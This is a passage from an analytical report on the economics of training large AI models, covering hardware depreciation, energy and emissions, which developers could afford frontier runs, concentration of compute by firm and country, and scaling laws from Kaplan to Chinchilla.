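Lohn and Musser knew that lower precision had made training two to three times faster since 2017, but treated this as a separate, temporary gain because chip designers can remove only so many bits before a model gets worse. That concern about future progress is reasonable. However, a buyer in 2021 who used the 5% figure would have underestimated the value of an A100 by half.

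Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate is also based on 32-bit speeds and implies that price-performance doubles every 26 months. They acknowledge that including lower-precision formats would make depreciation faster. However, more than doubling the rate, to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, raises their cost estimates by only 30% on average. Faster depreciation means a chip is worth less when training starts but loses value more quickly during the run, and these two effects partly cancel out.

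### Energy and carbon

The energy for a run follows from a formula that Patterson and colleagues set out:

energy = hours × chips × average power per chip × data-centre overhead

GPT-3's V100s drew an average of 330 watts each, including their share of the servers, and cooling and other overheads added 10%:

355 hours × 10,000 × 330 watts × 1.10 ≈ 1,290 MWh

Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 used 1,287 MWh of electricity. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industrial customers paid at the time, that would have cost about $90,000. This is less than 5% of GPT-3's amortised cost and about 2% of Li's rental estimate, so doubling the electricity price would raise either total by less than 5%.

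| Model | Energy (MWh) | Electricity at 7 cents per kWh | Tonnes of CO2 per MWh | Emissions (tonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | $90,000 | 0.429 | 552 |
| Gopher | 1,152 | $81,000 | 0.33 | 380 |
| GLaM | about 460 | $32,000 | 0.088 | about 40 |
| LaMDA | 451 | $32,000 | 0.056 | 25 |

Electricity accounts for a larger share of Gopher's amortised cost, about 11%, mainly because the hardware estimate is so low.

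Emissions depend heavily on location. *LaMDA* (2022) reports slightly more compute than GPT-3 but less than a twentieth of the emissions, mostly because its data centre had cleaner electricity. Newer chips and a mixture-of-experts design also helped reduce GLaM's emissions. Carbon estimates based only on compute and an average electricity supply can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Patterson and colleagues found that a widely cited outside estimate of emissions from an earlier Google project, an automated search for better network designs, was 88 times too high.

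*The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), by most of the same researchers, predicted that total emissions from training would fall during the 2020s if developers adopted efficient models, chips and data centres and chose places with clean power. Its main evidence was that machine learning had stayed at 10 to 15% of Google's energy use in sample weeks in 2019, 2020 and 2021, even as Google used machine learning more. But those years came before the largest increases in training. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the power needed for a frontier run has grown 2.2-fold a year, reaching 35 megawatts for Gemini Ultra in 2023. GPT-3's cluster had drawn about 3.6 megawatts. Frontier developers have added operations faster than the energy efficiency of each operation has improved.

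### Costs since 2021

The amortised cost of frontier runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% range 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Measured by rental cost or purchase price, the growth is 2.5-fold a year, so the choice of method affects the estimated cost of one model far more than the trend. Excluding models trained on TPUs raises the growth in amortised cost to about 3-fold a year. Since frontier compute grew about 4.2-fold a year after 2018, the cost of each operation must have fallen by around 40% a year.

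The most expensive run in Epoch AI's table is Grok 4, from July 2025, at $500 million. It cost 125 times as much as Megatron-Turing and used about 580 times the compute. Training GPT-4, from March 2023, cost $40 million, and the hardware used for the run cost about $800 million to buy.

Starting from GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest publicly announced training run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. The biggest 2026 runs that outsiders have estimated are GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. At Grok 4's cost per operation, they would have cost about $1.0 billion and $1.3 billion respectively, or somewhat less if their developers used newer chips.

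## How to tell who could afford a frontier run

The most expensive run announced in 2021 used up about $4 million of hardware and electricity, which thousands of companies and many universities could have afforded. Yet only about ten organisations are known to have trained and announced a model that year with more than 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. Besides money, they needed enough linked chips for enough weeks, engineers who could keep the chips in use, and spare compute for trial runs.

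### The developers of 2021

Epoch AI's *Compute-intensive models* lists models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, along with their countries, chips and how much access outsiders have. The table below covers the best-documented runs announced in 2021. Where the published details allow, the compute figures are based on six operations per parameter per token, which leaves out recomputation.

| Developer and model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Whose chips | Outside access in 2021 |
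|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nvidia, Megatron-Turing NLG | US | 8.6×10^23 | probably 3,360 A100s | Nvidia's | None |
| DeepMind, Gopher | UK | 5.0×10^23 | 4,096 TPU v3s | Google's, its sister company | None |
| Google, LaMDA | US | 3.6×10^23 | 1,024 TPU v3s | Google's | None |
| Google, GLaM | US | 3.5×10^23 | 1,024 TPU v4s | Google's | None |
| AI21 Labs, Jurassic-1 Jumbo | Israel | 3.2×10^23 | A100s | Rented from Amazon | Online service |
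| Inspur, Yuan 1.0 | China | 2.7×10^23 | 2,128 GPUs | Probably Inspur's | Online service |
| Naver, HyperCLOVA | South Korea | about 2.0×10^23 | about 1,000 A100s | Naver's | Naver's own products |
| Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, ERNIE 3.0 Titan | China | 3×10^23 to 10^24 | 1,920 V100s and Ascend 910s | Probably their own | Online service |

Inspur, a Chinese server maker, almost certainly counted recomputation when it reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days, or 3.54×10^23 FLOP, for Yuan 1.0. The model has 245.7 billion parameters and trained on 180 billion tokens, and eight operations per parameter per token give exactly the reported total. Without recomputation, the count is six operations per parameter per token, or 2.65×10^23 FLOP. This is about 15% less than GPT-3, although the reported total is higher than GPT-3's.

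ERNIE 3.0 Titan is harder to rank. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.04×10^24 FLOP would make it the largest run announced in 2021, ahead of Megatron-Turing. The estimate assumes that the model trained on 4 terabytes of text once, or 668 billion tokens at 167 million words per gigabyte. Epoch's entry for Yuan 1.0 gives that rate for English and 333 million for Chinese. ERNIE's text is Chinese, so using the Chinese rate would double the estimate. Baidu's paper supports only the conclusion that the model took more compute than GPT-3. If it trained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 did, the total was 4.7×10^23 FLOP.

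Two well-known Chinese models are missing from the list. Huawei's PanGu-α, from April 2021, has about 200 billion parameters, but Huawei and its partners trained it on only about 40 billion tokens. That comes to roughly 5×10^22 FLOP, half the threshold. They had 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, which could have done the work in three days at 30% utilisation. Either the run was very short or the chips ran far below their peak speed. The compute used to train the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's Wu Dao 2.0 is unknown, because it is a mixture-of-experts model and its parameter count alone is not enough for an estimate.

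*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) helps check how many entries could be missing. It identifies 81 models above 10^23 FLOP up to March 2024. Two appeared in 2017, two in 2020, 21 in 2022 and 42 in 2023, which leaves at most 14 for 2021 and early 2024 together. (The paper's summary gives 11 for 2020, but the models it names support a count of two.) Some developers may also have kept large models secret, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year.

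Nearly every developer in the table used chips that it or another company in its group already owned. AI21 Labs, a start-up, is the clearest exception. At Amazon's prices for A100s and Megatron-Turing's speed, its run would have cost between $1.4 million with a three-year commitment and $3.9 million on demand. No university led any of these projects.

### How many chips, for how long

A rough test of whether an organisation could manage a run is to divide the compute by what its chips can do in a day. The A100s that trained Megatron-Turing averaged about 94 teraFLOP/s of useful work, so for 10^23 FLOP:

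10^23 ÷ (94×10^12 × 86,400) ≈ 12,300 chip-days

| A100s available | Time for 10^23 FLOP | Time for Megatron-Turing (8.6×10^23) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 4.2 years | 36 years |
| 64 | 6 months | 4.5 years |
| 384 | 32 days | 9 months |
| 1,024 | 12 days | 3.4 months |
| 3,360 | 4 days | 32 days |

These times assume that the chips work as one machine. Holding one copy of Megatron-Turing took 280 A100s, so a university with that many scattered across its departments couldn't have trained it. With all 280 in one cluster, the run would have taken about a year. Smith and colleagues report that each eight-chip server in Nvidia's Selene had eight network adapters for exchanging results and two more for storage, and that 850 switches connected the servers.

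Few organisations could get such a cluster for only a month or two. Buying Selene's first 280 servers would have cost about $75 million, and Google rented out large groups of linked TPUs only on long commitments. An outsider therefore had to pay for years of use to do one short run, while a company that already had the machines for other work could lend them to a research team for a few weeks.

Engineers were also scarce. Megatron-Turing combined Nvidia's software for splitting layers with Microsoft's for pipelines and data parallelism, and its paper lists 20 authors. Both companies had published their code, but a team still had to fit it to a particular model and network, and a poor layout could halve the training speed. Engineers learned much of this from others who had done it before. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) cites salaries in the millions for the best AI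 scientists and a count of 180 faculty members whom large firms hired from North American universities between 2004 and 2018.

Developing a model, including the runs that are never published, takes a median of 2.2 times the compute of its final run, so an organisation aiming for a final run of 10^23 FLOP should have planned for about 2.2×10^23. The final run could also go wrong. Meta's OPT-175B needed 33 days of cluster time, but the run took about two months, and hardware failures forced engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times. An organisation that rents its cluster also pays for the time spent finding faulty servers.

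### The compute divide

Before GPT-3, researchers had already noticed the gap in computing power between large firms and most universities. Ahmed and Wahed called it the "compute divide" and tried to measure its effect on who publishes AI research.

"The De-democratization of AI," a 2020 paper by Nur Ahmed and Muntasir Wahed, covers 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI and 47 about other subjects, such as software engineering and mobile computing. For each conference and year, it counts the papers with at least one author from each group of institutions. One group was made up of 46 technology firms from the Fortune Global 500, and others were universities in different bands of the QS world ranking.

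Their turning point is 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on GPUs, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a surprising margin. To estimate what would have happened without deep learning, they used a method called generalised synthetic control:

1. From the 47 other conferences, it estimates the common ups and downs in each group's publications.
2. It measures how closely each AI conference followed those movements before 2012.
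3. It projects the AI conferences forward as if the old relationship had continued.
4. The effect is the difference between the real number of papers and the projection.

| Group | Average papers per conference and year | Effect on AI conferences after 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology firms | 23 | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | 67 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | 35 | +4.2 (could be chance) |
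| Universities ranked 101–200 | 32 | −0.1 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | 20 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | 22 | −5.6 |

Dividing the effects by the averages is misleading because the effects cover only the ten AI conferences, while the averages cover all 57. Ahmed and Wahed make this calculation when they write that universities ranked 301 to 500 published 25% fewer papers than they otherwise would have.

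The gains of firms and top universities also overlap, since a joint paper counts once for each group. Papers that firms wrote with universities rose by 41 per conference and year, while papers by firms alone rose by 8. Joint papers with top-50 universities accounted for 26 of the increase, and those with universities ranked 301 to 500 for 4. When Ahmed and Wahed divided the credit for each paper among its authors, the firms' gain halved to 22 and the top universities' gain fell to 18. All the other university groups, including those ranked 51 to 200, then showed a loss.

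The shift looks real. The projections closely match the actual numbers before 2012, and the effect disappears when Ahmed and Wahed apply the method to software engineering conferences or move the turning point to 2009. Universities ranked 201 to 300 show similar losses under the 2011 and 2018 QS rankings and the US News ranking. The smaller loss among lower-ranked universities is less certain, because it could be due to chance under the US News ranking.

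### Compute, data or salaries?

The study is much weaker evidence that computing power caused the shift. Deep learning's success in 2012 made chips, large datasets and trained researchers more valuable at the same time, and large technology firms had more of all three. Ahmed and Wahed discuss each, but their main method can't separate their effects.

Further evidence for the role of compute comes from a regression that combined the paper counts with OpenAI's estimates of the compute used by each year's best-known models. A rise of one standard deviation in that compute was associated with 29 more papers per conference per year for firms, 4 more for top universities and slightly fewer for universities below the top 100. But the compute measure has only one value per year for the whole field and doesn't show how many chips any firm or university had. Anything else that grew quickly after 2012,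 such as salaries or investors' interest, could therefore produce the same pattern.

The values are also doubtful, because the series reaches 186,000 petaFLOP/s-days in 2019, about 50 times the compute used to train GPT-3 a year later. The series seems to extend OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time beyond the models that OpenAI had measured.

The other evidence is the wording of abstracts at AAAI, a large AI conference, from 2012 to 2018. Terms for neural networks were relatively more common in papers from large firms. Lower-ranked universities wrote more about computational cost and about older methods that need less computation, such as support vector machines. This fits a shortage of chips better than a shortage of staff, but it could also be because departments had specialised in the older methods and were slow to change.

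Ahmed and Wahed also acknowledge that if firms moved researchers from other subjects into AI, they would have published less at the 47 comparison conferences, making their gains at the AI conferences look too large. The study also ends in 2019 and counts all kinds of papers, most of which needed far less than 10^23 FLOP. For the largest models, simple counts are better evidence. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023*, academia produced most significant machine-learning models until 2014, but in 2022 industry produced 32 and academia three. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues found above 10^23 FLOP, companies developed 71 and academic institutions two, with most of the rest coming from collaborations between them.

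### Borrowed computers

Researchers without their own cluster had to find someone to lend them one. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who met online in 2020, wanted to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. Google gave them free time on its TPUs through a programme for researchers, and in June 2021 they released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters trained on 402 billion tokens:

6 × 6.05 billion × 402 billion ≈ 1.5×10^22 FLOP

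The run used about a twentieth of GPT-3's compute. The machine was a "v3-256", which has 256 cores. At two cores per chip, that is 128 chips, an eighth as many as Google used for LaMDA. In 2022, the cloud company CoreWeave lent the group 96 A100s to train a model with 20 billion parameters, which also took less than 10^23 FLOP. Donations let volunteers train useful models that anyone could download, but the size of those models depended on how much computing power the donors provided.

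BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers coordinated by the company Hugging Face, got further by using a public machine. It began in 2021 and received time on Jean Zay, a French state supercomputer near Paris. In 2022 it trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 A100s for 117 days. *Compute-intensive models* estimates the training compute at 3.7×10^23 FLOP, assuming 30% utilisation, while counting operations over 366 billion tokens gives 3.9×10^23. Both figures exceed GPT-3's compute, although BigScience used only about a ninth as many chips as probably trained Megatron-Turing. The public computing centre could give the researchers enough time to make up for the small cluster. They still finished two years after GPT-3, and by then Google's PaLM had used more than six times as much compute as BLOOM.

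The United States considered a permanent version of this arrangement. Ahmed and Wahed had argued that governments might have to provide a "national research cloud". In June 2021, the White House and the National Science Foundation set up a task force that Congress had called for, to plan a National AI Research Resource of computing power and data for academics. In its final report, in January 2023, the task force asked for $2.6 billion over six years. The foundation began a smaller pilot in January 2024, using machines from government agencies and contributions from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. In 2025 it invited proposals for a centre to run the resource long term.

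Even the full plan would be small compared with what today's leading laboratories spend. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, 19 times the task force's budget for all six years. The plan would pay for a lot of university research, but not for training a frontier model.

### Does concentration matter?

One reason for concern is that outside researchers could use GPT-3 or Jurassic-1 only through a company's online service, without access to the parameters, and could not use Gopher or Megatron-Turing at all. Meta said it released OPT-175B partly because such models are difficult to study without the parameters. Ahmed and Wahed cite evidence that AI research from industry is harder to reproduce than academic work, and that firms and elite universities concentrate on a narrower range of topics. They also worry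 about who takes part in AI research. Microsoft alone published 3,302 papers at the AI conferences between 2000 and 2019, more than all the historically Black and Hispanic-serving colleges in the United States combined.

They also acknowledge that firms and universities may simply divide the work between them. They cite a study which found that academics who collaborated with industry produced more follow-up research, weighted by citations.

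The companies with the most chips also rent them to their rivals, which raises a concern about competition. A start-up that rents its cluster from a company with its own models depends on a competitor for computing power, its largest expense.

Any given result soon gets cheaper to match, but that doesn't help anyone reach the frontier. Meta's LLaMA-13B, from February 2023, outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks with about 7.8×10^22 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute. At the speed Meta reached with the larger LLaMA model, that takes about 6,100 A100-days, compared with 148,000 V100-days for GPT-3. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more at cloud prices in late 2023. GPT-3's compute had cost well over a million dollars per 10^23 FLOP to rent. But a month after LLaMA, OpenAI announced GPT-4, which had taken about 270 times as much compute as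 LLaMA-13B.

Released models spread access more directly, because people who download one don't have to repeat the training. OPT-175B became the first downloadable model above 10^23 FLOP in May 2022, and by March 2024, 38 of the 81 models in Rahman and colleagues' dataset were downloadable. In 2023, a University of Washington team adapted LLaMA-65B into a chatbot, Guanaco, in 24 hours on a single GPU. The adaptation took roughly 8×10^18 FLOP, about a seventy-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. The team reported that Guanaco reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance, though the benchmark had only 80 questions and another AI model judged the answers.

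The Washington team's work was possible only because Meta had released LLaMA, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Downloadable models also lagged behind in compute. Falcon-180B, the largest in early 2024, had used about a fifth as much as GPT-4, and 86% of downloadable models fell between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. Releases let far more people study and adapt large models, but a few companies still decided which ones to train.

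Some people see an advantage in fewer developers holding the largest models, since a company that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse harmful requests and cut off users who misuse it. Google withheld Parti, an image generator from June 2022 trained with about 4×10^23 FLOP, until it had "further safeguards in place". A government can also oversee a dozen developers more easily than a thousand. Rahman and colleagues note that both the European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, used training compute to decide which developers had to report.

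This protection is usually brief. Two months after Google announced Parti, the start-up Stability AI released the parameters of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained with much less compute. Falling costs therefore weaken this defence of concentration as well as the case against it. Concentration also does nothing to prevent misuse by the companies that hold the models.

### Concentration by firm in 2026

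In 2021, the cluster Microsoft had built for OpenAI had about 0.4% of the computing power of Nvidia's installed data-centre chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. The five developers with the most resources together probably used less than half of it. Epoch AI calls these figures more tentative than its usual data, especially for Google and Meta, which use their chips for much besides frontier models.

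| Developer | Estimated compute at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Mostly owned or rented |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Rented |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | Rented |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | Owned |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million | Owned by Google |
| Meta's AI laboratory | Roughly half of Meta's 2.3 million | Owned by Meta |

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. But about half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, and some of the rest went to uses such as recommendations. Counting all of a parent company's chips as belonging to its laboratory would roughly double the estimates for DeepMind and Meta.

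Owning chips no longer separates the companies that can afford a frontier run from those that can't, as it did in 2021. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent, because they have enough revenue and funding to reserve whole data centres. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has nearly as much computing power as all the Nvidia data-centre chips installed at the end of 2021. xAI is a rival of Anthropic, and Anthropic's other main suppliers, Google and Amazon, also develop models.

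### Concentration by country

The 2021 developers came from five countries, with the United States and China already in the lead. DeepMind, the only British developer on the list, belonged to an American company. Rahman and colleagues' 81 models include 43 from the United States, 19 from China and six from the United Kingdom, all six by DeepMind. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives similar proportions for a longer list in 2025, with over half from the United States and a quarter from China.

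Counting models understates the American lead in computing power, because a model just over 10^23 FLOP counts as much as one a thousand times larger. The chips themselves give a better comparison. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres from satellite images:

1. They measured the cooling equipment on the roofs and worked out how much heat it could remove. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment.
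2. They looked for signs that the buildings were running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the blurred colours of moving fans. Three of the four appeared to be in use.
3. They filled those three with the chips that Huawei was selling about four months before each opened, which gave 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs.
4. Each 910C is worth about 0.76 of an H100, so the total came to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

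Cottier and Bye put Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Their range for Horinger implies a share of 3 to 12%. The 7% figure implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. If it has 1.5 million, the higher figure given above, Horinger's share would be 5%. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

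Huawei had sold about 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, or 40% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are slower and it makes fewer of them. Memory limits Huawei most for now. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but expects the gap to narrow to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times, so slower chips will account for more of Huawei's shortfall.

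These figures omit some of the computing power that Chinese developers can use. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A US rule targeting such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. A Chinese laboratory that can afford to rent a frontier cluster may therefore also need to find a data centre with US permission to serve it.

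## How to get from compute to expected capability

A developer planning a larger training run in 2021 could calculate roughly how well the model would predict text, but nobody had a comparable formula for what the model would be able to do. Forecasts of capability therefore combined a well-measured curve relating compute to text prediction with a much looser judgement about which skills would come with better prediction.

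### From compute to error

The curve comes from Kaplan and colleagues, who trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured their error on text they had not seen. The error, or loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For well-designed runs, they found:

error ≈ (3.1×10^8 ÷ compute in petaFLOP/s-days)^0.050

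Error falls as compute to the power of −0.05. Doubling the compute lowers error by 3.4%, and ten times the compute lowers it by 11%. Halving the error would take about a million (2^20) times the compute.

Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, so the formula gives:

1. GPT-3, 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days: error ≈ 1.76
2. Megatron-Turing, about 9,950 petaFLOP/s-days: error ≈ 1.68
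3. Ratio: 2.7^−0.05 ≈ 0.95, or about 5% lower

An error of 1.76 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 17%, and an error of 1.68 means 19%. These values are specific to the web text that Kaplan and colleagues used and how they split it into tokens, but the 5% drop in error does not depend on either.

The capability expected from a given amount of compute depends on how the developer divides it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended increasing parameters in proportion to compute^0.73 and tokens in proportion to compute^0.27, so 2.7 times the compute would go to 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens. With that increase in compute over GPT-3, Microsoft and Nvidia tripled the parameters and used 10% fewer tokens to train Megatron-Turing NLG.

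The formula also predicts that error will fall toward zero as compute grows, although even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives a more general form, error = floor + A × compute^−α, and treats it as a fit to a limited range rather than a universal law.

### Why lower error does not say which skills appear

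The error is an average over all the text, and any one skill affects only a small part of that text, so a model can go from failing at arithmetic to doing it reliably with hardly any change in the average. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition rose from under 10% to 80% with 13.6 times the compute. For that increase in compute, the formula, which has no term for addition, gives only a 12% lower error.

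The way people score tests can make progress look more sudden than it is. Suppose a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others. It will get the whole answer right 13% of the time. If its accuracy per digit rises to 90%, it will get the whole answer right 73% of the time. A forecaster who saw only the scores for whole answers would miss much of the earlier improvement.

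### What scale bought in 2021

The broadest evidence from 2021 comes from Gopher, the largest of six models that Rae and colleagues trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The models ranged from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, and because the data was fixed, differences in their performance reflect size and compute. Across 152 tasks, Gopher beat the best of the smaller models by more than 25% on 79, by less on 57, and not at all on 16.

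Reading comprehension improved dramatically. On RACE, a set of multiple-choice school exams on which guessing scores 25%, the smaller models had barely learned anything:

| RACE exam | 417 million parameters | 1.4 billion | 7.1 billion | 280 billion (Gopher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 26.2% | 25.0% | 31.8% | 75.1% |
| High school | 27.2% | 26.0% | 30.6% | 71.6% |

A line through the first three results would not have predicted the fourth.

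Larger models also did much better in fact-checking, medicine, science and the humanities. In fact-checking, they were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at telling false claims from those that lacked enough evidence. Rae and colleagues concluded that the larger models improved because they knew more facts, not because they understood misinformation more deeply.

Performance on mathematics, logic and common sense improved much less. Gopher did worse than smaller models on abstract algebra and high-school mathematics, and Rae and colleagues thought scale alone was unlikely to bring breakthroughs in some kinds of reasoning. The common-sense result is weaker evidence of a limit, because the smaller models already did fairly well and had less room to improve. Percentage gains can also look large when the starting point is low. Gopher's largest gain was in detecting figures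 of speech, where accuracy tripled, but only from 16.8% to 52.7%.

Megatron-Turing used 1.7 times as much compute as Gopher and had almost twice as many parameters, but it led on three common-sense tests by only 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. It scored below Gopher on the high-school RACE exam, at 47.9%, but its developers used a different prompt format, so the two scores are not fairly comparable.

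### Chinchilla

In March 2022, DeepMind researchers explained why the extra parameters had bought so little. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and text. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and found which size had the lowest error at each level of compute.
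- They fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each. Error was high for models that were too small or too large, and the bottom of the curve gave the best size.
- They fitted one formula for error to all the runs, with separate terms for parameters and tokens.

In the first analysis, the best numbers of parameters and tokens both grew as compute^0.50. The second analysis gave exponents of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens, and the third gave 0.46 and 0.54. By the first estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should increase both the model's size and the amount of text by a factor of about 3.2. Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a model 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times the text.

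Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it gradually so that the model settles by the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and took some measurements partway through, when the learning rate was still high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

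To test the new rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, more than four times the text and about the same compute. Chinchilla won on nearly everything:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE, high school | 71.6% | 82.3% |
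| Natural Questions (facts, 64 examples in the prompt) | 28.2% | 35.5% |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and only four BIG-bench tasks. Because it was smaller, it also took less compute to run.

Other differences between the two models may have affected the comparison. Chinchilla used a better version of the training algorithm and stored its weights more precisely, and its training data covered more of the web, so it may have included more of the test material. DeepMind also had only these two runs at that scale. But other researchers have since confirmed that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, as *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) notes, although the best ratio depends on the quality of the text.

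### How badly the 2021 runs spent their compute

Chinchilla had 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows why this ratio stays nearly constant as models grow: extra parameters and extra tokens reduce error at similar rates, so neither pulls ahead. With 20 tokens per parameter, the usual formula for compute becomes:

compute = 6 × parameters × (20 × parameters) = 120 × parameters²

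Dividing a run's compute by 120 and taking the square root therefore gives the best model size. Hoffmann and colleagues' third analysis also lets us estimate the cost of a bad split:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ parameters^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ tokens^0.28

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Estimated error | Better use of the same compute | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 2.002 | 51 billion parameters, 1.0 trillion tokens | 1.961 |
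| Gopher | 1.1 | 1.993 | 65 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens | 1.942 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 0.5 | 1.991 | 85 billion parameters, 1.7 trillion tokens | 1.923 |

By this estimate, Megatron-Turing's error was 0.6% lower than GPT-3's, rather than 5% lower. A well-planned run could have matched Megatron-Turing with about 1.6×10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of what Microsoft and Nvidia used. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants fit the experiments poorly, but their own constants give almost the same gap, 0.7%.

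Developers in 2021 were following the best published advice, and they could make a model larger without more training text. A 520-billion-parameter model would have been the best size for its compute only if it were trained on 11 trillion tokens, using 40 times Megatron-Turing's compute.

Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest error for a given amount of training compute. A developer that expects many users can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer, since every answer then costs less. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. Such a model has a higher error than a model of the ideal size trained with the same compute, so an error estimate that assumes the ideal ratio will be too low.

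### Effective compute

Chinchilla achieved better results with the same number of operations. To include such gains in a forecast, researchers use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. If a new method reaches the old result with half the operations, effective compute doubles for the same training compute.

Here is how a forecaster could combine the three sources of growth over two years, starting from Megatron-Turing:

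1. Spending: 2.4 times a year, or 5.8 times in two years
2. Computation per dollar: about 1.75 times a year, or 3.1 times
3. Training compute: 5.8 × 3.1 ≈ 18 times
4. Algorithms: compute needed halves every 8.4 months, a gain of 7.2 times
5. Effective compute: 18 × 7.2 ≈ 130 times

The first two rates come from the cost estimates for frontier runs, and together they give the 4.2-fold yearly growth in training compute. That figure already includes better hardware, so multiplying by hardware improvement again would count it twice. With Kaplan and colleagues' formula, 18 times the compute lowers error by 13%, and 130 times lowers it by 22%.

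Step 4 is by far the least certain. The estimate behind it has a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts the two-year gain in effective compute between 56-fold and about 700-fold.

### How fast algorithms improved

The 8.4-month figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or a standard collection of newspaper text. They fitted a scaling law in which each year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as multiplying a model's parameters and training tokens by a fixed factor. Over the whole period, growth in compute contributed more to performance than better algorithms did.

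Ho and colleagues cite two earlier studies of image recognition that found similar rates. Hernandez and Brown reimplemented published image classifiers in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute than in 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2022 that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every nine months.

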